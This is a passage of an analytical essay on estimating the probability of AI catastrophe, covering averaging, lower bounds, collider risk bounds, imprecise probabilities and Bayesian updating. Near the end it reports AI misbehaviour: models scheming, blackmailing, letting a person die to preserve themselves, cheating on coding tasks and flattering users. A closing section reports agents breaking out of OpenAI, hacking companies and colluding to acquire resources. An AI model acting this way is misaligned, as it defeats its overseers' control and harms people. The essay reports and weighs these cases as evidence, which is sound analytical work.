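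Since the program draws each step separately, the ordinary average of its results should be close to the product of the average answers, 18.7%. Almost all of the fall to 1.6% comes from the choice of average, and uncertainty about the steps has not lowered the risk.

The comparison with aliens helps show why. Bates quotes Scott Alexander's example of a God who flips a coin and makes ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of none, so nobody should be surprised to see an empty sky. The average in that case is a number of civilisations, not the probability that any exist, whereas for AI the average is already the probability people want to know. Geometric averages are easier to justify when the numbers are several people's forecasts of one event, but Bates presents the results as worlds that humanity might be living in.

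Bates thought the spread of results mattered more than the headline estimate, and the essay is more convincing on this point. If half the possible worlds are fairly safe and a few are terrible, finding out which kind we live in would be very useful. In the survey, the most informative question was whether people could contain a misaligned AI. The 14 experts gave a 76% chance that its power would grow until it disempowered humanity, compared with 57% for the whole group.

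Drawing the steps separately also loses any correlation between a respondent's answers. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may also think containment is hard, but the program takes the two answers from different people. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and did not find a way to fix this.

### How much dependence matters

A simple example separates the effect of the average from the effect of dependence. Suppose catastrophe requires six steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9.

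| Calculation | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the geometric means | (√(0.1 × 0.9))⁶ = 0.3⁶ | 0.07% |
| Multiply the ordinary averages, with the steps independent | 0.5⁶ | 1.6% |
| Average the products, with all steps high or all low together | (0.9⁶ + 0.1⁶) / 2 | 27% |

The inputs are the same in every row, and the largest answer is more than 360 times the smallest. Anyone who wants the probability of catastrophe can discard the 0.07%, for the reason given above. But both 1.6% and 27% are correct, each under its own assumption about how the steps are related. (That 1.6% is also Bates's headline and Silver's product is a coincidence in Bates's case. Silver's is the same sum, six halves multiplied.)

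Even when the steps are independent, a few of the possible combinations account for most of the risk. In two thirds of the combinations, the risk is 0.07% or less. The one combination in 64 with all six steps at 0.9 has a risk of 53% and contributes more than half of the 1.6% average.

Even a modest chance that the steps are dependent raises the estimate considerably. If there is a one-in-four chance that a common cause makes the steps move together, and they are otherwise independent, the probability is 0.25 × 27% + 0.75 × 1.6%, or 7.8%, about five times the figure for independent steps.

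Writers disagree about what the common cause might be. Soares thinks that if the first surprising steps come true, some underlying force is probably at work, which should make the later steps look much more likely. Carlsmith agreed in principle, and suggested a very fast rise in AI's abilities or general human incompetence as possible causes. But he could see no strong link between how hard alignment is, when AI arrives and how well governments respond. His best candidate was that Yudkowsky might be right about most things. He proposed making any such cause a premise of its own. In the example, the premise would be that all the steps are at 0.9, with a stated probability of one half that people could dispute.

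## Arguments that the probability cannot be very small

People who distrust an exact figure like Carlsmith's 5% often give a lower bound instead. Hubinger gave his credence as over 10%, and many rationalists hold that the chance of an AI catastrophe must be at least 1%, however uncertain everything else is. A lower bound excludes every smaller credence, even though it sounds more modest than a single number, so anyone who states one needs to explain why a sceptic should not say one in a million. The usual reasons are mostly about how often people are wrong rather than about AI.

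### A million similar predictions

Scott Alexander made the best-known case in two blog posts of August 2015. In the first, *Stop Adding Zeroes* on Slate Star Codex, he answered the journalist Dylan Matthews, who had written that a donation to an AI safety charity might cut the risk of extinction by 10^-17 or by only 10^-66, and that nobody could tell which. Alexander imagined a researcher who wins the lottery twice in a row and then faces a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb in a single second, just as a presidential election between Trump and Sanders ends in a tie. He multiplied rough chances for these events and got 10^-65, ten times the 10^-66 that Matthews had offered as a serious possibility.

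The second post, also on Slate Star Codex, responds to an estimate that people actually defended. An online calculator had asked users how likely dangerous superintelligence was within a century, and the lowest answer it offered was 0.01%. Several readers complained that this was far too high, and one put human-level AI this century at "maybe 1 in a million or less". Alexander replied that someone with that credence should be able to make a million equally confident predictions about technology and get about one wrong. At 25 a page, the predictions would fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace*.

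People do much worse than that in experiments. Alexander reports that people who say they are 99% sure of their answers to true-or-false trivia questions are wrong about 20% of the time, and those who claim a one-in-a-million chance of error are wrong about 5% of the time. Experts who rule out a technology also have a poor record. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce it.

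Alexander knew that the argument has exceptions. For example, anyone can write a million true sentences of the form "this ticket holder will not win the lottery". He compares this to darts. Hitting the red half of a target a million times in a row takes extraordinary skill, but if all but a millionth of the target is red, a poor player can be just as confident of hitting red. The trivia results come from questions with two possible answers, where a guess is right half the time, so they can't be used to work out what share of the possible outcomes are AI catastrophes.

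The test can also show that a probability is too high. Someone who gives each of the million predictions at least a 1% chance of failing must expect at least 10,000 of them to fail. The blogger titotal calls this mistake "humility bias" in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. He imagines a friend, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything. Ed therefore gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a caldera-forming eruption within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's is about 700 times too high.

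Survey results suggest that many people have no stable estimate of the risk. As titotal recounts, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000. People seldom answer in thousandths of a percent, so asking for a percentage may itself keep answers from falling below around 1%.

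There is still a good argument against extreme confidence that has no model behind it, and the reader who gave human-level AI one chance in a million now looks badly wrong. But refuting one in a million doesn't establish 1%, which is 10,000 times higher. Alexander makes a better argument for a minimum of that size by naming a route to human-level AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that human intelligence is mostly a rat's brain scaled up, and a 10% chance that researchers can build a rat-level AI this century. Then the chance of human-level AI is at least 1 in 100, whatever other routes add. A sceptic can dispute either number by discussing brains and computers, which is what the argument should be about.

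### The chance that a reassuring argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the point about fallibility into a formula. Let X be a catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument for its improbability is sound. A scientist who calculates a tiny risk has only found P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

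Since the first term cannot be negative,

P(X) ≥ P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world. Suppose also that such arguments have a serious flaw 1 time in 1,000, and that if this one does, the risk is 1 in 100. The probability of disaster is then at least 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the physicists made a mistake. (Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both factors in their own example, and get about one in a million.)

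The possibility of a flaw in a calculation matters more when the calculated probability is smaller. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Even if the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw are both one in a million, the overall probability of disaster is at least 10^-12, which is 10^28 times higher than 10^-40.

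There is some evidence for the first factor. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in top journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. An argument can also fail because its theory or model is wrong. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out lithium-7's contribution. A second, independent argument lowers the floor a great deal. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, both fail one time in a million, and the floor in the example drops from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million.

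The second factor, the risk if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues concede that hardly anyone would claim to know it. This matters more for AI than for colliders, because no accepted calculation puts the danger of superintelligence at one in a billion. If a sceptic is 90% sure of an argument that AI is safe, the floor is 1% only if they grant a 10% chance of catastrophe should that argument fail, and 10% only if they grant that catastrophe would then be certain. The floor therefore depends mostly on an ordinary judgement about how dangerous AI is, which the two sides were already disputing.

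Ord and colleagues point out that the same reasoning limits how high an estimate can be. Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99%. If his argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and humanity would have an even chance of survival in that case, his estimate should not exceed 95%.

### A bound drawn from physical evidence

Physicists have also produced a different kind of bound, based on observation. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a negatively charged "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of quark matter that would absorb one nucleus after another until it consumed the Earth.

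Cosmic rays constantly strike the Moon with enough energy to cause collisions like those at RHIC, and they have not destroyed it. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) identified a gap in this argument. A strangelet made on the Moon might move at nearly the speed of light and break up, whereas RHIC could make slow ones that survive. They therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space, which would also produce slow strangelets. These would gather in the gas that forms stars, and a star that contained one would end in something like a supernova. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae per thousand years. If strangelets add at most 50% to that rate, the chance of making one must be below 10^-19 per collision. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, so the risk is below 2 × 10^-9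 a year, or 2 × 10^-8 over its planned ten years.

This upper bound rests on the exploding stars that astronomers would have seen if the danger were greater. The lower bound of "at least 1%" rests instead on what people do not know. There is no comparable evidence for superintelligence, since nobody can look around the galaxy and count the civilisations that built it.

Even this bound was less reassuring than physicists claimed. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that the bound allows a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time, about 63% if the true risk equals the bound. He stressed that the bound is not an estimate, since the true risk could be zero, but argued that anyone who relies on the bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if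 the risk were that large. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 × 10^-8 amounts to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would authorise an experiment certain to kill 120 people. British policy on nuclear waste limited the risk of killing about five people to one in a million per year. Scaled up to the whole population, the same standard requires a risk below about 10^-15 per year.

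Brookhaven's reviewers first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but dropped the phrase after Kent complained. In their revised report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues declined to say what risk would be acceptable and relied mainly on theoretical reasons why dangerous strangelets should not exist. They also described how the supernova bound could fail, writing that "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions." If strangelets decayed after a little more than a ten-millionth of a second, they would vanish before reaching any star, but one made at RHIC might still last long enough to do harm.

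Kent added in a 2015 note that the reviewers' bounds from the Moon's survival correspond to a risk at which the Moon would have met, on average, one deadly strangelet in its lifetime. At that risk, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival favours zero risk over a risk at the bound by a likelihood ratio of only 2.7. A bound that excluded only the risks under which the Moon had less than a 5% chance of surviving would be three times as high.

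RHIC also provides a test of Ord's formula. It had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed another gap in the safety argument: people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, so survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. That supports the claim that safety arguments often contain flaws. But when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, their bound was 10^-12 a year, lower than before, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean that the danger is greater.

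Mehta (2025), in *Ronak_Mehta's Shortform*, compares Kent's figures with the 10% to 25% that people now give for extinction by superintelligence, and expects that we will look back on such odds with horror. People's tolerance for risk differs strikingly between the two cases, but Kent's figures are an upper bound from astronomy, while the 10% to 25% is a range of personal credences.

### A floor under any strange claim

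The philosopher David Thorstad objects in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that if fallibility alone could justify a probability of at least 1%, it would do so for almost any claim. His target is a family of claims about the far future, including claims about AI. When critics find such a claim implausible and short of evidence, he says, its defenders often reply that it still deserves "just 1%", and that 1% is enough when the stakes are so high. Thorstad calls this the nontrivial probability gambit. For comparison, he invents the "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols without end. Any argument against that scenario might also contain a mistake, so the same reasoning would give it a probability of at least 1%.

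Arithmetic supports Thorstad here, because at most 100 incompatible futures can have a probability of 1% each, and people can invent as many as they like, so nearly all of them must be far less likely. He would put the probability of the time of carols below 10^-100. That is wildly overconfident by Alexander's standard, since it makes the time of carols much less likely than the tornado, the meteorite and the other examples, but Thorstad needs only the weaker claim that the default probability is very low.

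Ord and colleagues had considered a version of this objection, that their formula would forbid people from dropping a pencil in case it ended the world. They replied that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. This justifies dropping the pencil, but it doesn't remove the floor on the probability. The philosopher Richard Chappell, whom Thorstad was criticising, answered in the comments that people disagree about which claims are initially implausible, and that neither side may treat its own prior as the default. That seems fair, and it counts equally against treating 1% as the default.

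AI catastrophe differs from the time of carols because people have described how it could happen, and many who build AI systems take the description seriously. Those facts may well justify a credence above 1%, and if they do, the general reminder that people make mistakes adds little support.

### Even odds on what?

Another argument for a large probability is that, since nobody knows, the odds should be even. This is the principle of indifference, and its answer depends on how one divides the possibilities, as the case of "catastrophe", "stagnation" and "flourishing" showed. Slate Star Codex gives two examples of dividing them badly. A believer who says that Hell either exists or doesn't, and so has a 50% chance of existing, has lumped together the many ways for there to be no Hell. Someone who notes in 2015 that 150 million Americans are eligible for the presidency, and so gives Hillary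 Clinton one chance in 150 million, has divided the possibilities far too finely.

A continuous quantity may have no natural division into equally likely cases. Suppose a forecaster knows only that training AGI will take between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP, roughly the range from Cotra's lifetime anchor to her evolution anchor. If the forecaster treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, the chance that 10^30 FLOP is enough is 6/17, or 35%. If the forecaster treats every amount of computation as equally likely, the chance is about 1 in 100 billion, because nearly all the numbers below 10^41 are close to 10^41. Both estimates correctly apply the principle of indifference to the same limited knowledge. Orders of magnitude seem the better choice here, but the reason comes from knowledge of how computing grows rather than from the principle.

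### When the top of a range decides the average

Someone who tries to avoid the problem by spreading belief over a huge range of probabilities can accidentally end up with an overall probability that isn't very small. In a draft post, *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, titotal imagines a journalist asking a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a simulation that somebody will switch off. The cosmologist has no idea, but when pressed for numbers he gives a 1% chance that the probability lies between 10^-100 and 10^-99, another 1% that it lies between 10^-99 and 10^-98, and so on up to 1. A few days later he reads that he has predicted a 1 in 230 chance of doom.

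The journalist's sum is correct. For a belief spread evenly over the orders of magnitude from a to b, the average is

(b − a) / ln(b / a)

and, as with Bates's simulated worlds, the ordinary average is the one that gives the probability of the event.

| Range of possible probabilities | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-10 to 1 | 10^-5 | 1 in 23 |
| 10^-100 to 1 | 10^-50 | 1 in 230 |
| 10^-1,000 to 1 | 10^-500 | 1 in 2,300 |
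| 10^-100 to 0.1 | about 10^-50 | 1 in 2,300 |

In the cosmologist's case, 90% of the average comes from values between 0.1 and 1. Removing those values cuts the average tenfold, and so does extending the bottom of the range from 10^-100 to 10^-1,000, though he has no view about either. A commenter under the post replied that the problem is the prior, not the averaging, and that a standard "uninformative" prior for a yes-or-no event would have given 50%. The commenter is right, because a prior that looks like ignorance can contain a strong claim about the top of the range, and that claim has to be defended.

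Estimates of AI risk often have the same structure. In the same draft, a woman named Harriet gives 5% to a view on which doom is almost certain, 70% to one on which it has a 1% chance, and 25% to one on which it has a one-in-a-trillion chance. Her total is 5.7%, and 5 of those 5.7 points come from the first view. Anyone who says "there must be at least a 5% chance that the pessimists are right" has likewise set a floor of about 5%, and the whole argument is then about that 5%. Comparing many dangers introduces a further bias, because if the estimates contain large random errors, the highest-ranked danger has probably been overestimated. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) examines this effect, known as the optimizer's curse.

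### Lower and upper probabilities

A Bayesian with a precise credence could state it instead of saying "at least 1%", so the phrase makes more sense from someone who has no single number. Some philosophers and statisticians represent such a person's belief by a range or set of probabilities, and call this imprecise probability. A page on the philosopher Adam Elga's paper, *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, gives his example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. No particular credence that the next object is toothpaste seems right, and a range such as 10% to 80% looks more honest. DiGiovanni defends ranges on similar grounds, arguing that anyone who settles on one exact number favours some weightings of the evidence over others for no good reason.

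The statistician Peter Walley interpreted such ranges in terms of bets. For a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, the lower probability is the highest price at which a person is willing to buy, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they are willing to sell. For a precise Bayesian, the two prices are the same. Someone who says "at least 1%" will pay a cent for the ticket but has not said at what price they would sell it.

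Walley's approach also shows what a record of failures can support. One of his models keeps every prior that carries the same weight as Laplace's, which is worth two past trials. After s successes in n trials, the range for the next trial is

s/(n + 2) to (s + 2)/(n + 2)

Before any trials, the model's range of probabilities runs from 0% to 100%. After AI's 70 failures, it runs from 0% to 2/72, or 2.8%, with Laplace's 1.4% in the middle. The upper probability falls as failures accumulate, but the lower one stays at zero until the first success. In this model, a minimum probability above zero for an event that has never happened therefore has to come from an argument about how it might happen.

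Ranges suit much of what forecasters already do. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave answers from about 1% to about 40%, and that range may describe his beliefs better than the single figure of 5%. In arguing for action on AI, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that people in other fields normally manage risks using imprecise and contested probabilities.

### What ranges cost

The main drawback of using a range of probabilities is vague advice. Suppose a precaution is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. For someone whose range is 1% to 40%, the precaution is worthwhile at some probabilities and wasteful at others. Under the usual rule, one option is better only if it is better at every probability in the range, so neither taking the precaution nor skipping it is better here. A contributor to *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* accepts this result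 but adds that people can still choose on other grounds, since nobody needs to resolve their uncertainty about the whole future to know that they shouldn't kick puppies.

Elga thinks there is a deeper problem, which he illustrates with two bets on the next object from the bag. The first loses $10 if the object is toothpaste and wins $15 if it isn't, and the second does the reverse, so taking both guarantees a profit of $5. A person with a precise credence will always want at least one of them, because the first is favourable below 60% and the second above 40%. But for someone with a range of 10% to 80%, each bet has an expected loss at some probabilities in the range, so the rule allows them to refuse both and forgo the guaranteed $5. Defenders can reply that a sensible person would consider the two bets as a pair. That answers the example, but it makes each choice depend on which other choices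 the person expects to face.

Evidence can also make a range wider. Suppose a person puts the probability of AI catastrophe between 1% and 40%, and someone tosses a fair coin without showing the result. Someone who knows the future then says only whether the two "match", meaning heads with catastrophe or tails without it. If they match, the probability of heads equals the probability of catastrophe, so it goes from exactly 50% to a range of 1% to 40%. If they don't match, it becomes 60% to 99%. Either way, the person has learned something true but now knows less about the coin than before, and could have predicted this in advance.

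Ordinary evidence can have a milder version of the same effect. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of catastrophe changes the range of 1% to 40% to 3% to 67%. The odds at the top of the range are 66 times those at the bottom, both before and after the update. As long as everyone in the range assigns the same likelihood ratio to the evidence, no amount of it will reduce this factor of 66, although enough of it will push both ends towards 0% or 100%.

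## Changing the estimate when evidence comes in

News about AI should change someone's credence in catastrophe only if the news was more probable under one hypothesis than under another. If people who expect a catastrophe and people who expect a good outcome were equally confident that companies would keep releasing more capable models, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a new release shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the danger. Learning that an AI system deceived its testers should raise the estimate if such deception is more likely when a catastrophe is coming than when it isn't.

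Weak evidence can add up. If each observation has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, 31 independent observations raise a probability from 5% to about 50%. But 31 articles about the same deception count as only one observation.

### Today's credence is an average of later ones

Bayes' rule also limits how people can expect their own credences to change. Suppose a person is about to see exactly one of the results e₁ to eₙ. If a catastrophe C happens, it happens together with one of those results, so P(C) is the sum of the terms P(C and eᵢ). By the chain rule, each term equals P(eᵢ) × P(C | eᵢ), which gives

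P(C) = Σ P(eᵢ) × P(C | eᵢ)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule will adopt P(C | eᵢ) as their credence in C after seeing result eᵢ. Their current credence must therefore equal the average of the credences they might hold afterwards, weighted by how probable they think each result is.

Carlsmith applied this to AI in a 2023 essay. He noticed that many people, himself included, grew more worried when a better model came out, even if they had expected it to be better. Suppose someone now puts the risk at 5% but thinks there is an even chance that the next model will raise their estimate to 30%. Even if their estimate would otherwise drop to zero, the average is 15%, so it should already be at least that high.

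People can still reasonably expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles downstream. You think one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. A mile on, you will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. The likely rise of 2 points balances the less likely fall of 8, since 0.8 × 2 = 0.2 × 8. Similarly, a person who expects superintelligence to arrive and probably to be safe should grow somewhat more worried as it gets closer.

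The averaging rule also limits the chance anyone can give to a large rise in their own credence. If a credence is c, and there is a chance q that it will later be at least x times as large, then c ≥ q × xc, so q can't be more than 1/x. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Carlsmith applies this to Thorstad's former estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, 1 in 5 million. Someone with that credence can allow at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. (Thorstad has since called the figure too generous, and doubts that such estimates make methodological sense.) The same limit applies to extreme pessimists. Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, can allow at most a 1% chance that he will ever drop to 99%.

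Carlsmith's own 5% estimate failed the test. He had given a 65% chance that somebody could build the systems he was worried about by 2070, so the 5% implied a risk of only about 8% once such systems were possible. He realised he expected to be much more frightened than that when faced with a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. He more than doubled his estimate and now thinks the 5% was wrong.

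This reasoning depends on trusting one's future self. Carlsmith admits that someone who knows they will panic on a plane should not raise their estimate of a crash today. He trusts his later self about AI because that self will have seen more, and he calls this a judgement call. A sceptic who expects to get caught up in a general panic could reasonably decide not to trust their later self.

The rule also shows that some changes of mind are not Bayesian updates. Carlsmith's estimate once moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. For someone who follows the rule, the chance of going from 1% to 10% is at most 1 in 10, and the chance of coming back is at most 10 in 11. The chance of a round trip is therefore at most 1 in 11, and the chance of three in a row is less than 1 in 1,000. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimate depends on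 which part. That seems likely, so a p(doom) given in an interview may partly reflect what the speaker was thinking about that day.

### When rival theories predict the same present

Updating doesn't change an estimate if the evidence favours neither side. An early 2026 LessWrong essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that this is true of AI. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same figure from the available evidence. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, even though nobody has watched such an impact, because astronomers agree on the mechanics and each new observation narrows down the orbit.

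The essay contrasts two views of superintelligence. Yudkowsky compares it to an incoming asteroid, while Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Another year without a catastrophe is consistent with both views. If both predict everything seen so far equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior.

A small model shows when this is exactly right. Let a be the chance that somebody builds superintelligence in a given year, and d the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. The probability of n years without superintelligence is

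P(n years without it) = (1 − a)^n

The formula does not contain d, so a person whose beliefs about a and d are independent to begin with will learn nothing about d from any number of such years. Statisticians would say that d is not identifiable in this model, meaning that different values of d would not produce different patterns of data. The data can still set limits. If everyone came to agree on a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives this decade, the chance that it arrives and causes a catastrophe could be anything from 0% to 60%. The economist Charles Manski calls this partial identification.

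### Why Bayesians expect to agree in the end

Bayesians usually answer worries about the prior by saying that enough data will wash it out. Theorems support them, under certain conditions. Suppose two people compare the same two hypotheses using a series of independent observations. For each of them,

log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios

The prior contributes a fixed amount. If one hypothesis is true and the other predicts differently, each observation adds, on average, a positive amount in favour of the true one. The sum therefore grows without limit, and both people end up nearly certain of the true hypothesis.

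In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result that doesn't require the observations to be independent. If two people agree about which events have zero probability, each should be certain that their forecasts will become arbitrarily close given enough shared evidence. The theorem no longer guarantees this if one person gives zero probability to something the other thinks possible. The essay cites a proof by Nielsen and Stewart that rational people can then stay polarised forever, even when they see the same evidence.

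The 1962 theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement can take. Two people can meet its conditions and still disagree about superintelligence until it is switched on, which is too late to help anyone decide whether to build it.

Convergence is slower still when people disagree about which way a piece of evidence points. In the essay's example, a new model finds a large number of unknown software flaws. A follower of Yudkowsky might conclude that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them. Someone else might see a warning that will push governments to regulate in time. If both start at 10%, and one applies a likelihood ratio of 2 and the other a ratio of 1/2, they end at about 18% and 5%.

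Both have followed Bayes' rule. "Catastrophe" covers many different stories, so its likelihood is a weighted average of theirs, as it was for the Enigma codebreakers. Two people can agree on how probable the software flaws are in every story and still get different ratios because they weight the stories differently.

The essay treats the gap between two such people as a random walk, in which each observation widens or narrows the gap by one step. If a fraction p of the observations widen it, and p is below one half, closing a gap of D steps takes D/(1 − 2p) observations on average. A gap of 10 steps takes 10 observations if none widen it, 50 if 40% do, and 500 if 49% do. If more than half widen it, the gap may never close.

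The essay also argues that no finite stretch of history can confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", because "permanent" means that recovery never comes. This is a fair objection to broad definitions of existential catastrophe, but it doesn't apply to a forecast that AI will kill everyone by 2036.

### Evidence from the everyday world

A commenter objected that the essay proved too much. If intelligent aliens saw a moon-sized object heading straight for their planet, they could work out what would happen from physics and geology, even if the planet had never had an impact. In the same way, the commenter wrote, people learn an enormous amount about algorithms, economics and politics just by looking around, and arguments about AI catastrophe consist largely of claims about these subjects. With such evidence, an ideal reasoner could outweigh any prior.

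The essayist replied that the aliens know the mechanism, whereas the dispute about AI is over the mechanism itself. A lot of data doesn't help anyone choose between the two theories if both predict all of it.

That reply is valid, but it assumes that the two theories predict all of it, which the commenter denied. In the small model, d drops out because nothing people can observe today depends on it. In reality, the danger depends partly on how well training gives an AI the aims its developers want, and researchers can study that in existing systems. The question is then how much they can learn about superintelligence from those systems.

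Suppose that some bad behaviour has a 20% chance of appearing in today's systems if superintelligence will be dangerous and a 5% chance if it will be safe. Seeing the behaviour then multiplies the odds of danger by 4. But suppose these figures apply only if today's systems and superintelligence go wrong for the same reasons, and that otherwise the behaviour has a 12.5% chance either way. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the reasons are the same would multiply the odds by about 1.9, and someone who thinks there is a 10% chance would multiply them by about 1.1. Evidence from today's systems therefore counts, but it barely changes the estimates of people who doubt that it carries over to superintelligence.

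Yudkowsky and Soares do doubt it, because engineers can test their ideas only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the ideas must then work the first time on systems that can. In the LessWrong discussion *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, one participant accepts that the two situations differ but says they may still be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The difference alone doesn't settle whether results from the weaker systems will hold for the stronger ones.

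### Is the theory of doom falsifiable?

The sharpest attack on the pessimists' use of evidence came from three founders of the AI company Mechanize. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining every new fact afterwards and predicting none in advance. (Barnett is not the Barrett of the fault trees.) They have an interest in the outcome because, as they acknowledge, their critics think Mechanize's work will destroy the world. Their argument still deserves an answer, and the fairest test is to check what both sides had said before each piece of evidence appeared.

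Barnett and colleagues say first that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models. This seems to be true, since Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, dates the book's basic story mostly to 2005 to 2008. But a theory that did not predict an event becomes less probable only relative to a rival that did, and Barnett and colleagues cite no such prediction of their own.

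Barnett and colleagues' second example is stronger. Millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations unlike anything in the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. They think the theory most naturally predicts that users would catch such plots, and that its supporters did not expect such capable systems to be so easy to make friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares answer, in effect, that the likelihood ratio is 1, because chatbots that developers trained to sound friendly would sound friendly whatever their goals were.

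Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plan to poison everyone, but nobody believes that without specific evidence. The comparison works because office poisonings are extremely rare, so the prior is tiny and a ratio of 1 keeps it tiny. For superintelligence, the two sides disagree about the prior, so a ratio of 1 leaves both of their estimates unchanged.

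Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence of their own. In online material for the book, they list six kinds of bad behaviour:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and tried blackmail.
- Several models chose to let a person die to save themselves, in a scenario Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- The chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
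- ChatGPT became a flatterer after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users into delusion or suicide.

They write that one would expect this if AIs have alien drives, but not if it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating, bigotry and flattery are thoroughly human, so these behaviors fit "human drives" better than alien ones.

Both can be right, because a likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses and they have chosen different alternatives to compare against. The list is good evidence against the view that making AIs nice is easy, but it does little to distinguish alien drives from human ones, since language models learned from human writing and would probably misbehave in human ways either way. A reader of the essay added that the distinction may matter less than it seems, because a person who became superintelligent could be very dangerous too.

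The averaging rule is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky and Soares. If bad behaviour in tests raises their credence, good behaviour must lower it. Suppose blackmail in tests had an 80% chance if their theory is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Someone who gave the theory a 50% chance should raise that to 67% if the tests show blackmail and lower it to 25% if they don't. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried researcher in 2018 say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. The rule forbids this, though it does allow one result to change the estimate much more than the other. If the dangerous behaviour will appear only in much more capable systems, as another reader argued, then its absence today is only weak evidence against the theory, but the milder versions that do appear are also only weak evidence for it.

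The two sides did disagree in advance about how smoothly AI would progress. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, and smoother still as investment grew, while Yudkowsky expected progress to become choppier as superintelligence came closer. A defender of Yudkowsky says that Yudkowsky never claimed to know how AI would progress from year to year, only where it would lead. METR's time horizons have since risen along a fairly regular curve. This is some evidence for Christiano, but it is limited because Yudkowsky expected the big jumps to come late. Smooth progress also supports the argument by Barnett and colleagues that AIs will spend a long time strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but not to defeat humanity, and that people can use this time to find and fix problems.

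### The Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026 both sides got much more dramatic evidence. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post for the book's first anniversary, that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and reached the internet, and that by July they were hacking other companies. The post also describes groups of agents working together to cheat on their tasks, acquire resources and investigate their own mortality.

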